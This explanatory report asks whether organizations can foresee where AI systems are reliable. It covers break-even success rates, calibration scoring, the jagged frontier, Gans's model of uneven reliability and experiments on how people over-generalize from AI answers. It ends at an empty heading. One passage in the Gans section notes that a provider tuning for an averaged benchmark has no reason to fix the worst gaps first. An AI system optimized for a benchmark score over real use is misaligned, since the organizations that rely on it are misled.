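# Can organizations predict which tasks current AI will perform reliably?

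## What it means to predict whether an AI system will do a task reliably

Companies, public agencies and other organizations regularly decide whether to give a task to an AI system, usually before they have seen the system do it. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text (and often images) to answer questions and write documents and code. An *agent* is such a system carrying out a task of many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The same model can do one task well and fail at another that looks similar, which makes the decision harder than it is for ordinary software. A *feasibility judgement* is the decision-maker's estimate, before use, of whether an AI system will do a proposed task well enough. Researchers can measure how good these judgements are once they have defined what counts as the AI doing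 the task and what counts as a good judgement.

### Three questions in one proposal

A government department that can afford one or two AI projects might have to choose among four proposals: a system that helps officials check grant applications, one that summarizes large numbers of documents, a chatbot for the department's website, and one that decides which patients with a chronic disease should get support first. All four are hypothetical cases in the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025. The department has to judge which of them "will work", a phrase that covers three separate questions.

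Whether an AI system does a task correctly is a separate question from whether people work better or faster with it, once they have read and corrected its output, and from whether the project pays off after the department has paid for licences, training, checking and mistakes. For the grant checker, doing the task correctly means flagging applications that lack a required document and passing those that have them all. The UK guidance leaves technical tests of AI systems outside its scope because, although they provide useful information, finding out what a system changes in a public service takes a different approach and broader evidence. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (2025) likewise lists performance, effectiveness and value for money as separate things to measure.

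Evidence that an AI tool saves time does not show that it raises productivity or is good value for money. In the last three months of 2024, the Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook, with 1,000 licences for its staff. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that Copilot users produced presentation slides over seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed corrections. Data analysis in Excel took them longer and was less accurate, although staff diaries had suggested that Copilot might save time on it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports that some staff spent extra time generating images, partly because they would not have taken on the task without the tool. The evaluation found that Copilot saved most users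 some time, found no evidence that this raised productivity, and left value for money for later study. Productivity was not its main focus, so the lack of evidence does not prove that there was no gain. The 2024 tool is also long out of date. Still, a department that asked only whether staff saved time would have reached a much more favourable conclusion than one that also asked about productivity and value for money.

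### Capability and reliability

A *task* here is a piece of work specified well enough that someone can say whether a given result is acceptable. "List the applications that lack a signed budget" is a task because an official can check whether the list is right, while "Help with grants" is too vague to judge that way.

The meaning of a score depends on what counts as success. The research organization Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models scored 65 percent on average. That figure is the share of a grading rubric that the models fulfilled. The share of jobs a manager would have accepted could be much lower. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six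 models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions, which include the software around the model. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test organizer's standard setup and 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to the provider's models, according to Elias Mercer in EconoTimes (2026). Both scores are correct, but an organization that reads the higher one and then uses a different setup does not yet know how well the model will perform.

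*Reliability* is the probability that a system does a task acceptably each time, over the range of cases that come up in use. The difference between reliability and capability is clearest over runs of cases. A system that is right on 95 percent of cases gets five independent cases in a row right 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), and twenty in a row only 36 percent of the time. If the department needs batches of twenty applications without a mistake, nearly two in three batches will fail. A demonstration that allows retries can make a system look almost perfect when it isn't reliable. A system that succeeds on 60 percent of independent tries will succeed at least once in four tries 97 percent of the time, but on all four only 13 percent of the time.

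This multiplication assumes that an error on one case doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, which is often false. Applications on the same template may cause the same error, and a vendor's update may change the system's behaviour on every case at once. When errors cluster, error-free batches are more common than the multiplication predicts, and the other batches contain more errors. At the extreme, a 95 percent system gets every case right in 95 percent of batches and every case wrong in the rest. The department therefore can't calculate its chance of an error-free batch from the average success rate alone. Depending on how errors cluster, a 95 percent system's chance of getting five cases in a row right can be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent, and its chance of getting twenty right can be anywhere from zero to 95 percent.

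Whether failures follow a pattern matters for another reason. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks every time from one that fails at random at the same rate. An organization can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it cannot identify such tasks for the second. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in two test sets, one of web research and file handling and one of simulated customer service. They found that agents able to solve a task often failed when given the same task again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed it.

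Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a wider sense than the one here. Their definition includes how well an agent handles rewording and technical faults, and whether it can identify when it is likely to fail. They found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability in this sense. The newest models in their sample date from mid-2026 and are no longer the strongest.

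### How reliable is reliable enough

The answer depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs. Let B be the gain from a success and C the loss from a failure, both compared with doing the work as before, and let p be the probability of success. On average, each use of the AI then brings pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that each grant application an AI system checks correctly saves a department £10 of staff time, and each one it gets wrong costs £190 to put right. The system must be right 95 percent of the time (190/200) for the department to break even. If it is right 93 percent of the time, the department loses an average of £4 per application.

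When a success gains as much as a failure loses, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used this case in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* to test whether language models choose their work sensibly. They offered the models contracts for programming tasks that paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. To maximize its expected earnings, a model should accept only the tasks it thinks it has a better than 50 percent chance of completing.

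Human review can greatly lower the success rate needed to break even. Suppose a clerk checks each result at a cost of £4, catches every error, and does the failed cases by hand, as the department would have done without the AI. A success now gains £6 and a failure loses only the £4 spent on checking, so the break-even point drops from 95 percent to 40 percent. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. In practice, clerks miss some errors, and properly checking some kinds of work may take about as long as doing it.

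The rule has two weaknesses in practice. First, it treats all failures as equally harmful, so where one failure in a thousand could expose private data or harm a patient, C has to include that rare case or the result will mislead. Second, it needs a value of p for the task at hand, which users have to estimate, perhaps poorly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the use of AI as an information problem because users care about reliability on the task in front of them but typically see only coarse signals of overall quality.

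### How to score a judgement

If people give their feasibility judgements as probabilities, anyone can score them for calibration and discrimination once the outcomes are known. An assessor can have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so about 80 percent of the tasks given an 80 percent chance of success should succeed. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, even if the probabilities are all too high or too low.

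In a hypothetical example, an assessor gives five proposals a 90 percent chance of success and another five a 30 percent chance. Three of the first group and two of the second succeed.

| Stated chance | Proposals | Successes | Squared error per success | Squared error per failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.65 |
| 30 percent | 5 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.25 |

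Her calibration is poor, especially for her most confident predictions. The proposals she gave a 90 percent chance succeeded only 60 percent of the time. The *Brier score* measures her overall performance as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. The errors in the table add up to 2.90, so her score is 0.29. The department would have done better, with a score of 0.25, by ignoring her predictions and assuming a 50 percent chance for every proposal, which requires no knowledge of them.

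Yet her ranking carried some information. The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random success was rated above a random failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. In nine of them she rated the success higher, in twelve she rated both the same, and in four she rated the failure higher. Nine plus half of twelve is 15, and 15 out of 25 is 0.60. (Conventions differ here. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, and would put her at 0.36.)

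If she had said 60 percent and 40 percent instead of 90 and 30, her AUROC would have stayed at 0.60 and her Brier score would have improved to 0.24, slightly better than the know-nothing answer. Whether the change matters to the department depends on its break-even point. At 50 percent, it would approve the same five proposals either way. At 80 percent, it would use her original numbers to approve five projects that succeed only 60 percent of the time, but with the better-calibrated numbers it would approve none. A department that only wants to pick the most promising few from a long list can tolerate poor calibration as long as the ranking is right.

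A Brier score depends on how often proposals succeed. If 80 percent of them do, an assessor who gives every proposal an 80 percent chance scores 0.16 without being able to tell which ones will succeed. Ten proposals is also a very small sample. Even a perfectly calibrated assessor would see three or fewer successes among five independent proposals rated at 90 percent about 8 percent of the time, so this record is a reason to suspect poor calibration but doesn't establish it.

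### The jagged frontier

AI systems do not fail mainly at what people find difficult, so managers cannot judge proposals for using AI as they would judge assignments for staff. The *jagged frontier*, a name that comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants, is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, which does not follow how hard the tasks seem to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. The tasks included counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family, but on average they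 were right every time in only 85.8 percent of families. The top scorer, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. So a model can answer one simple question correctly and fail on a close variant, even though in the same year AI assisted formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, since the researchers built the families from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has become harder to describe. DeepMind's evidence suggests that this is too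 strong for pictures, though it may well be closer to the truth for written work. If failures have become harder to describe, managers will also find them harder to foresee.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people can foresee these failures. Theoretical work derives conclusions from stated assumptions, for example about when a good average will mislead a user, but involves no measurement. In experiments, researchers compare people who have an AI system with people who do not, or ask people to predict its answers, under controlled conditions that may be unlike an ordinary office. Expert ratings and forecasts record what informed people believe AI can do or will soon do, and they are evidence about the AI only so far as those beliefs prove right. In measurements on real work, models do tasks from actual jobs and graders judge the results, which provides strong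 evidence of whether the AI does the task correctly but little evidence of whether a project is worth its cost. Predictive models use statistics on how past successes and failures relate to features of the tasks to estimate the chance of success on a new one. AI systems can also estimate their own chances before they start, as the models did in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues. A *pilot*, a limited trial on an organization's own work before wider use, comes closest to the cases that will matter, but it takes time and may include too few of them to distinguish a 90 percent system from a 95 percent one. Records of deployed projects can show what an organization got for its money, but only for approved proposals, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out.

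## A mathematical model of uneven reliability

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, published a mathematical model of the jagged frontier in January 2026. It describes a user who knows how good an AI system is on average but not how good it is at the task at hand. The paper contains no measurements of any AI system, so it can show why reliability could be hard to predict, but not whether this is true of a given system.

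### Known points on a line

In the model, each task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number. The correct answer varies along the line as Brownian motion, a random walk with infinitely small steps. The difference between the answers to two tasks is random, with a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but even a short move along the line can change the answer.

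The AI has the exact answer at scattered points, which stand for whatever its training or search tools cover well. Everywhere else it interpolates, so its answer lies on the straight line between the known answers on either side. Given those points, no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error, which is

ab / (a + b),

where a and b are the distances to the nearest known point on the left and on the right. In the middle of a gap 8 metres long the error is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, and one metre from the end it is only 0.875. The average over a whole gap of length X is X/6.

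Most of this model comes from the economics of science. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) used the same line and random walk to study which questions researchers should take up. Its decision-maker can see which answers are known and leaves a question alone when the nearest known answers are too far away. Gans's main change is that the user can't see which answers are known.

The user can do without the AI, for a payoff of zero, or use it, for a payoff of 1 − error/q. The tolerated error, q, is the gain from a perfect answer divided by the loss from one unit of squared error. It is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and low when they do a lot of harm.

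### Why the average gap misleads

Gans illustrates the user's problem with a bridge. The known points are pylons, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, so an engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20 percent of the way on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the walker's average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates an average of at most 6 metres should stay off the bridge, although it seems safe by the engineer's average.

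Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. A randomly chosen place is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, simply because long gaps take up more room. If the average gap is 1/λ, where λ is the number of known points per unit of length, the average gap around a random task is

(1 + CV²) / λ,

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge it is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 again. With perfectly even spacing it is zero and the paradox disappears. Gans's main case scatters the points at random, which makes CV equal to 1, so the gap around a random task averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary average.

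Since the average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, the expected error on a random task is 1/(3λ). A user who cannot see the known points should therefore adopt the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

Suppose there is one known point per unit of length and an organization tolerates an error of 0.25. If it tests the AI by giving every gap equal weight, it will estimate an error of 1/6 and expect a payoff of 0.33 per task. In use, its staff will encounter an error of 1/3 and a payoff of −0.33. When the known points are scattered randomly, adoption makes sense only if such a test shows an error of no more than half the tolerated level. If the test shows an error between half the tolerated level and the full level, managers will approve a system that loses value in use, and Gans expects staff to lose trust in it.

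### More known points, or a better view of them

In this model, a stronger AI system has more known points. Doubling the number of pylons on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and reduces the average span length under the walker to 3.4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80 percent of the walk. Adding more points at random also shortens the gaps without changing their proportions. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

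The failure rate can still fall when the proportions stay constant, because an organization's tolerance usually stays the same when a new version comes out, and fewer tasks then exceed it. Gans's formulas give the following figures for three densities of known points, where a payoff of 1 would mean perfect answers to every task.

| Density of known points | Payoff from using the AI on every task | Tasks with expected error within tolerance | Payoff for a user who can see the local error |
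|---|---|---|---|
| Half the break-even density | −1.00 | 35 percent | 0.18 |
| Break-even density | 0.00 | 61 percent | 0.34 |
| Twice the break-even density | 0.50 | 88 percent | 0.55 |

Doubling the density from the break-even point cuts the share of surprises, meaning tasks outside the tolerance, from 39 to 12 percent, even though the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same.

The last column describes a user who knows the expected error on each task beforehand and declines the tasks where it is too high. This user gains something even from an AI system that an uninformed user should reject. The information adds 0.18, 0.34 and 0.05 to the best an uninformed user can do, which is zero in the first two rows. It is worth most when the AI is almost good enough to use on everything. Gans draws the same conclusion about human review, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses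 it prevents.

Local information also helps a user decide when to pay for a slower "reasoning" mode. Gans treats reasoning as an extra, imperfect clue to the answer that the user buys at a fixed price per task. Reasoning greatly reduces the error in wide gaps between known points but hardly changes it near a known point, so an informed user can reserve it for tasks where it is worth the price.

A provider can also choose where to add known points. On a bridge with one 8-metre span and one 2-metre span, an extra pylon in the middle of the longer span lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of the shorter span lowers it only to 6.6. The engineer's average falls from 5 to 3.3 metres in either case. A provider that wants a better score on a test that averages the way the engineer does therefore has no reason to start with the worst gap.

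### Learning where the AI is reliable

In practice nobody hands the user a map of the errors. The user has to build one by trying tasks and checking the results, which Gans treats as a statistical learning problem. Each check gives a noisy reading of the error at one place, and the user assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. In the most favourable case the user always tests the task they are least sure about. After t tests, the greatest uncertainty left anywhere on the map, m, then satisfies

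m ≤ 4s²γ / (t − t₀),

where s² is the noise in a single check and t₀ is the number of tests it takes to bring the uncertainty down to that level. The remaining term, γ, is the most information that t tests could give about the whole map. It grows slowly if errors change smoothly from task to task, and fast if they change abruptly or if tasks differ in many ways at once.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on how many dimensions the tasks vary along. If the map is about as rough as a random walk, halving this bound takes roughly four times as many tests with one dimension and 64 times as many with five. A team that uses one template for one kind of document could learn its map fairly quickly, but a team with open-ended work might never finish.

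The inequality that Gans calls a "speed limit" on learning is an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains. It guarantees that a systematic tester learns at least this fast, but it does not rule out faster learning. It therefore supports the claim that learning may be slow in varied work, but not that it must be.

Most organizations also can't test wherever they are least sure, because a failed test on live work may do harm. Gans therefore considers a cautious user who gives the AI a task only if the estimated error on it, plus a safety margin, is within the tolerance, and who gets feedback only from those tasks. This leads to what he calls the *abstention trap*. Suppose a department stops using an AI system to read budget tables after several mistakes, and the next version reads them correctly. If the department now uses the system only for letters, it won't learn from its own experience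 that the system has improved at tables, and it won't benefit from the improvement until someone tries a table again.

The trap depends on users being unable to learn about a task from their experience with sufficiently different ones. Users find improvements more easily when these are close to what they already do, because good results there also raise their confidence in neighbouring tasks. A department can also escape the trap if it hears about the new version from others or regularly retests the tasks it has ruled out. Gans also assumes that a new version is never worse at any task. If an update does make performance worse on some tasks, relying on the old map is dangerous as well as wasteful.

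### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of these conclusions depend on few of the model's assumptions. Whatever the pattern of errors, a user who knows where the AI is reliable and can choose not to use it elsewhere does at least as well as one who must use it for everything or not at all, as long as gaining that knowledge takes fewer resources than it saves. An average over test questions can differ from the average over an organization's own tasks, however many dimensions the model has. People who never retry a task get no evidence from their own use that the AI has improved at it. The factor of two, the threshold of 1/(3λ) and the constant proportions are much more sensitive to the model's assumptions.

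Gans's model has one dimension, but he acknowledges that real tasks differ in many ways at once. To allow for this, he replaces the gaps with cells, each made up of the tasks closer to one known point than to any other, and shows that a random task is still more likely to fall in a large cell. But this effect can be tiny when there are many dimensions. *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (Irlbeck, Kabluchko and Müller, 2025) cites a proof by Alishahi and Sharifitabar that, for randomly scattered points, almost all cells have nearly the same volume once the number of dimensions is large. The factor 1 + CV², applied to volumes, therefore falls towards 1 as dimensions are added.

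Tasks' distances from the nearest known point also become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. On a line, only about 7 percent of these distances fall within 10 percent of the radius expected to contain one known point. In 100 dimensions, all but about 3 in 100,000 do. If known points were simply scattered at random, the AI would then be about equally far from what it knows on almost every task, so a jagged frontier would need another cause. An obvious candidate is training data that cover some subjects far better than others, and Gans mentions uneven density as an extension of the model. The one-dimensional version fits a narrow workflow better than office work in general.

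**Ideal interpolation.** The AI in the model makes the best possible use of what it knows. A real system can only do worse, so 1/(3λ) is the smallest error to expect from a given scatter of points. Meeting the threshold is therefore necessary for adoption but may not be enough. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) gives some support for treating neural networks as interpolators, with a theory in which trained networks interpolate between their training examples under some conditions.

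*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) uses a similar idea to derive how fast errors should fall as networks grow. If the data effectively vary in d dimensions, the average loss should be proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −4/d. Doubling the parameters would halve the loss when d is 4 but reduce it by only 13 percent when d is 20. Sharma and Kaplan tested the prediction on image classifiers, language models and artificial data. If it holds for the kinds of tasks organizations care about, doubling a system's size would reduce its error on varied work by less than half.

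Gans's model also leaves out failures unrelated to distance from known points, such as the inconsistency between runs that Rabanser and colleagues found. Even with a complete map of average reliability, a user could not predict which run would fail.

The inspection paradox assumes that the user's tasks are spread evenly along the line. Carnehl and Schneider also give all questions equal weight, which they describe as a simplification. If tasks are spread unevenly, a test can also make an AI system look worse than it will be in use. For example, someone who spends 90 percent of the way on the bridge's short spans meets an average span of 2.6 metres, well below the engineer's 5. In a second paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) states that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most frequent tasks are those the system handles worst. He recommends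 that providers publish scores by type of task, so that each organization can weight them by its own mix. That mix may change with the system, and some researchers argue that a better model can do worse when people choose which tasks to give it.

If losses are proportional to squared error, an uninformed user needs to know only the average squared error. If large errors cause disproportionately greater losses, for example through lawsuits, the spread matters too. Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of expected error/q. If it has the same weight as the original penalty, the tolerated error has to be at least 0.64/λ instead of 0.33/λ. A high-stakes user may then do better with a system that is worse on average but has fewer very wide gaps.

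The result of many office tasks is either acceptable or not, so squared error does not apply to them. For these tasks, the break-even rule for the probability of success replaces Gans's threshold. An organization can still misjudge that probability because of the inspection paradox if failures are concentrated in a few common kinds of case and the test includes only one example of each kind.

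## Experiments on how the public predicts AI performance

Users in Gans's model learn where an AI system is reliable by checking its answers and assuming that similar tasks have similar errors. Real users also generalize from experience, but they have their own ideas of which tasks are alike and which are hard. Since 2023, researchers have measured these ideas by asking members of the public to predict an AI system's answers, or the time they would save by using it, then comparing these predictions with the results. Most participants were paid volunteers on online platforms who worked on short tasks. A manager with weeks to study a proposal may judge differently, but probably starts with similar assumptions.

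### From one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied what people conclude from a single AI answer. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers call the rule behind these revisions the *human generalization function*. It maps an AI system's answer to one question to a person's belief that the system will answer another correctly.

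The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, which cover academic subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most pairs did not change people's minds. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would, and showed more of those to later participants. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

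People's revisions were fairly predictable. BERT distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. These figures measure how well BERT predicted people, not how well people predicted the AI. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For random pairs, BERT estimated a 46 percent chance of revision after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. The difficulty of the first question also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colours did little to raise people's confidence in the AI's answer to a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one was more likely to change it.

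These rules are sensible for judging a person, since someone who can calculate an economic quantity can usually do arithmetic. But when participants saw that Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, had answered an economics question correctly, they became more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The model also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, Rambachan explains that people generalize about language models the way they do about other people, but the models' patterns of expertise are unlike a person's.

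### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues also make a formal point about how to compare models. A model's performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. On a benchmark, h is the same for every model. If one model answers correctly everything that another does, and more besides, it can't get a lower score. But users choose what to ask, and their choice may depend on the model. The better model can then have the lower success rate.

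Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. But after seeing the stronger model succeed at multivariable calculus, the user infers that it can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the stronger model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly, or 67 percent.

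The stronger model provides 100 more right answers along with 100 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The example is therefore mainly a warning about work where mistakes have serious consequences.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of which one dominates the other, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The better model fails on at least one question and the weaker one succeeds on at least one, so a user who asks each model only that question will see the weaker one do better. The proof does not establish how often real users choose questions this badly.

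To find out, the researchers compared eight models from the 2023 generation. They used a score that gives credit for believing in a model's right answers and for doubting its wrong ones. The score weights the credit for doubt by C/B, the loss from a failure divided by the gain from a success, so each weight corresponds to a break-even probability. The table gives the scores for three of the models. Higher scores are better.

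| Model | Break-even at 50 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at 50 and 90 percent and worst at 99 percent. A likely reason is that people tend to form a good impression of a model that is usually right, and they extend that impression to questions it will get wrong.

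The experiment provides good evidence that people generalize too freely from a strong model's successes, but little evidence that a stronger model leaves its users worse off when mistakes are especially harmful. At 99 percent, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about answers that were wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means that, on questions it got wrong, people's estimated confidence that it would answer correctly averaged a little over 60 percent, and the figure for Alpaca was about the same. The gap of 0.013 in a sample of 500 question pairs could easily be due to chance, although the ranking does run roughly from the smallest models to the largest. The score also leaves out how many mistakes each model makes, because the researchers divide it by the highest score the model could have reached. GPT-4's users might therefore still have lost less in total. No participant used a model for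 a task, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think.

### Hard for people, hard for AI

*Human projection* is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, and in August 2023 they gave every problem to ChatGPT 3.5. It solved 82 percent, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult the problems were for people. It failed about a fifth of both the easiest and the hardest problems.

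In December 2023, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. A separate group of 222 estimated the chance that a random participant had solved them. Both groups could earn small bonuses for accurate forecasts. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. For every 10-percentage-point increase in human difficulty, forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for people.

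The mean forecast of ChatGPT's success rate was 80 percent, close to the real rate. But people expected it to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, which was roughly 10 points too high for the easiest and more than 15 points too low for the hardest. They were also too certain, with 43 percent of all forecasts at exactly 100 percent. These forecasts would have given an organization a nearly correct estimate of how often the AI would succeed overall, but little help in deciding which problems to give it.

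The slope may be flatter for ChatGPT because people project only about half of human difficulty onto AI or, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, because they expect machines to be better at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for human performance was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People may therefore treat AI as a very able person, for whom difficulty makes less difference.

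Difficulty also affected how people changed their forecasts after seeing a result. The researchers revealed ChatGPT's answer to one problem and asked for a new forecast on another. A success raised forecasts more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy for people. This is the correct way to update if ability lies on a single scale, as it roughly does for pupils taking a mathematics test. A pupil who fails an easy problem is probably weak. But ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more informative about its performance on other problems than its failures on hard ones.

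### All-or-nothing adoption

A user who projects human difficulty will tend to give AI all of the work or none, even after a lot of experience. Dreyfuss and Raux prove this for a user who projects fully, knows how well people do, and believes a single level of ability determines an agent's success on every task. Numbers from one of their experiments help show why. The last three rows of the table use the logistic curve common in educational testing, which is one of the curves their proof covers.

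| | Success on grade-school problems | Success on high-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78 percent | 23 percent |
| AI, actual | 66 percent | 66 percent |
| AI, as the user sees it after using it only on high-school problems | 96 percent | 66 percent |
| AI, as the user sees it after using it only on grade-school problems | 66 percent | 14 percent |
| AI, as the user sees it after using it equally on both | 90 percent | 42 percent |

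The best arrangement is to give AI the high-school problems and people the grade-school ones. A user who tries this sees the AI solve 66 percent of problems that only 23 percent of people can solve. If ability lay on a single scale, an agent this able should solve 96 percent of the grade-school problems, so the user gives the AI those too. The AI does worse on them than the user expected, but the user still attributes all its results to one level of ability, and the level that fits them best is higher than people's on both kinds of problem. More data of the same sort won't change this conclusion. If the user had started by giving the AI the grade-school problems, it would have seemed less able than people, and the user would have given it no problems of either kind from then on.

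Using no AI at all is always stable in this model, for the same reason as in Gans's abstention trap. In this example, it is also a worse mistake than using AI alone. With equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the best arrangement succeeds 72 percent of the time, AI alone 66 percent, and people alone about 50 percent.

To test the prediction, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants make 60 decisions in August 2024, half on each kind of problem. Each time, they gave the problem to a person or to the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end, they chose a person or the AI to do ten more problems of each kind. Some participants were shown an AI called "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Others were shown a "black box" described without reference to humans. The AI's success rate was the same in both cases.

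At the end, 34 percent of the 59 people who worked with Morgan gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of the 58 who worked with the black box. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group and 73 percent of the black box group chose the best arrangement. So most people learned to divide the work, which a user who projected fully would never do, and the plainer presentation seems to have helped more of them learn it.

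These groups are small, and the difference in over-adoption is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, who did not have the labels "grade school" and "high school", people also over-adopted less with the black box but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of them misjudged which problems were hard for people. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but its effect on over-adoption remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations. An organization could easily apply the finding by giving an AI tool a neutral name and description during a trial.

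### Mistakes no person would make

Strange mistakes can lead people to reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that staff have checked, so its answers are sound but sometimes address a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is useless. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless, but few people would misunderstand the question that way.

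The researchers collected pairs of real exchanges in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. In the summer of 2024 they showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For half the participants, the useless answers reflected reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other half, unreasonable ones. The unreasonable misunderstandings reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75 percent more. Afterwards participants could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable misunderstandings, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable ones. In the next three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3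 percent) and about 6 in the second (1.3 percent) used it.

All the answers came from the same chatbot, yet the two groups reached different opinions of it. When someone compares two products, bizarre errors might well be a sign of the worse one, but the experiment did not test that. Another limitation is that Dewey looks up prepared answers, whereas most current chatbots write new ones. The result is still a reason to weigh mistakes in a pilot by their consequences, since a few odd ones may otherwise largely determine the staff's opinion.

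### Expecting abilities to move together

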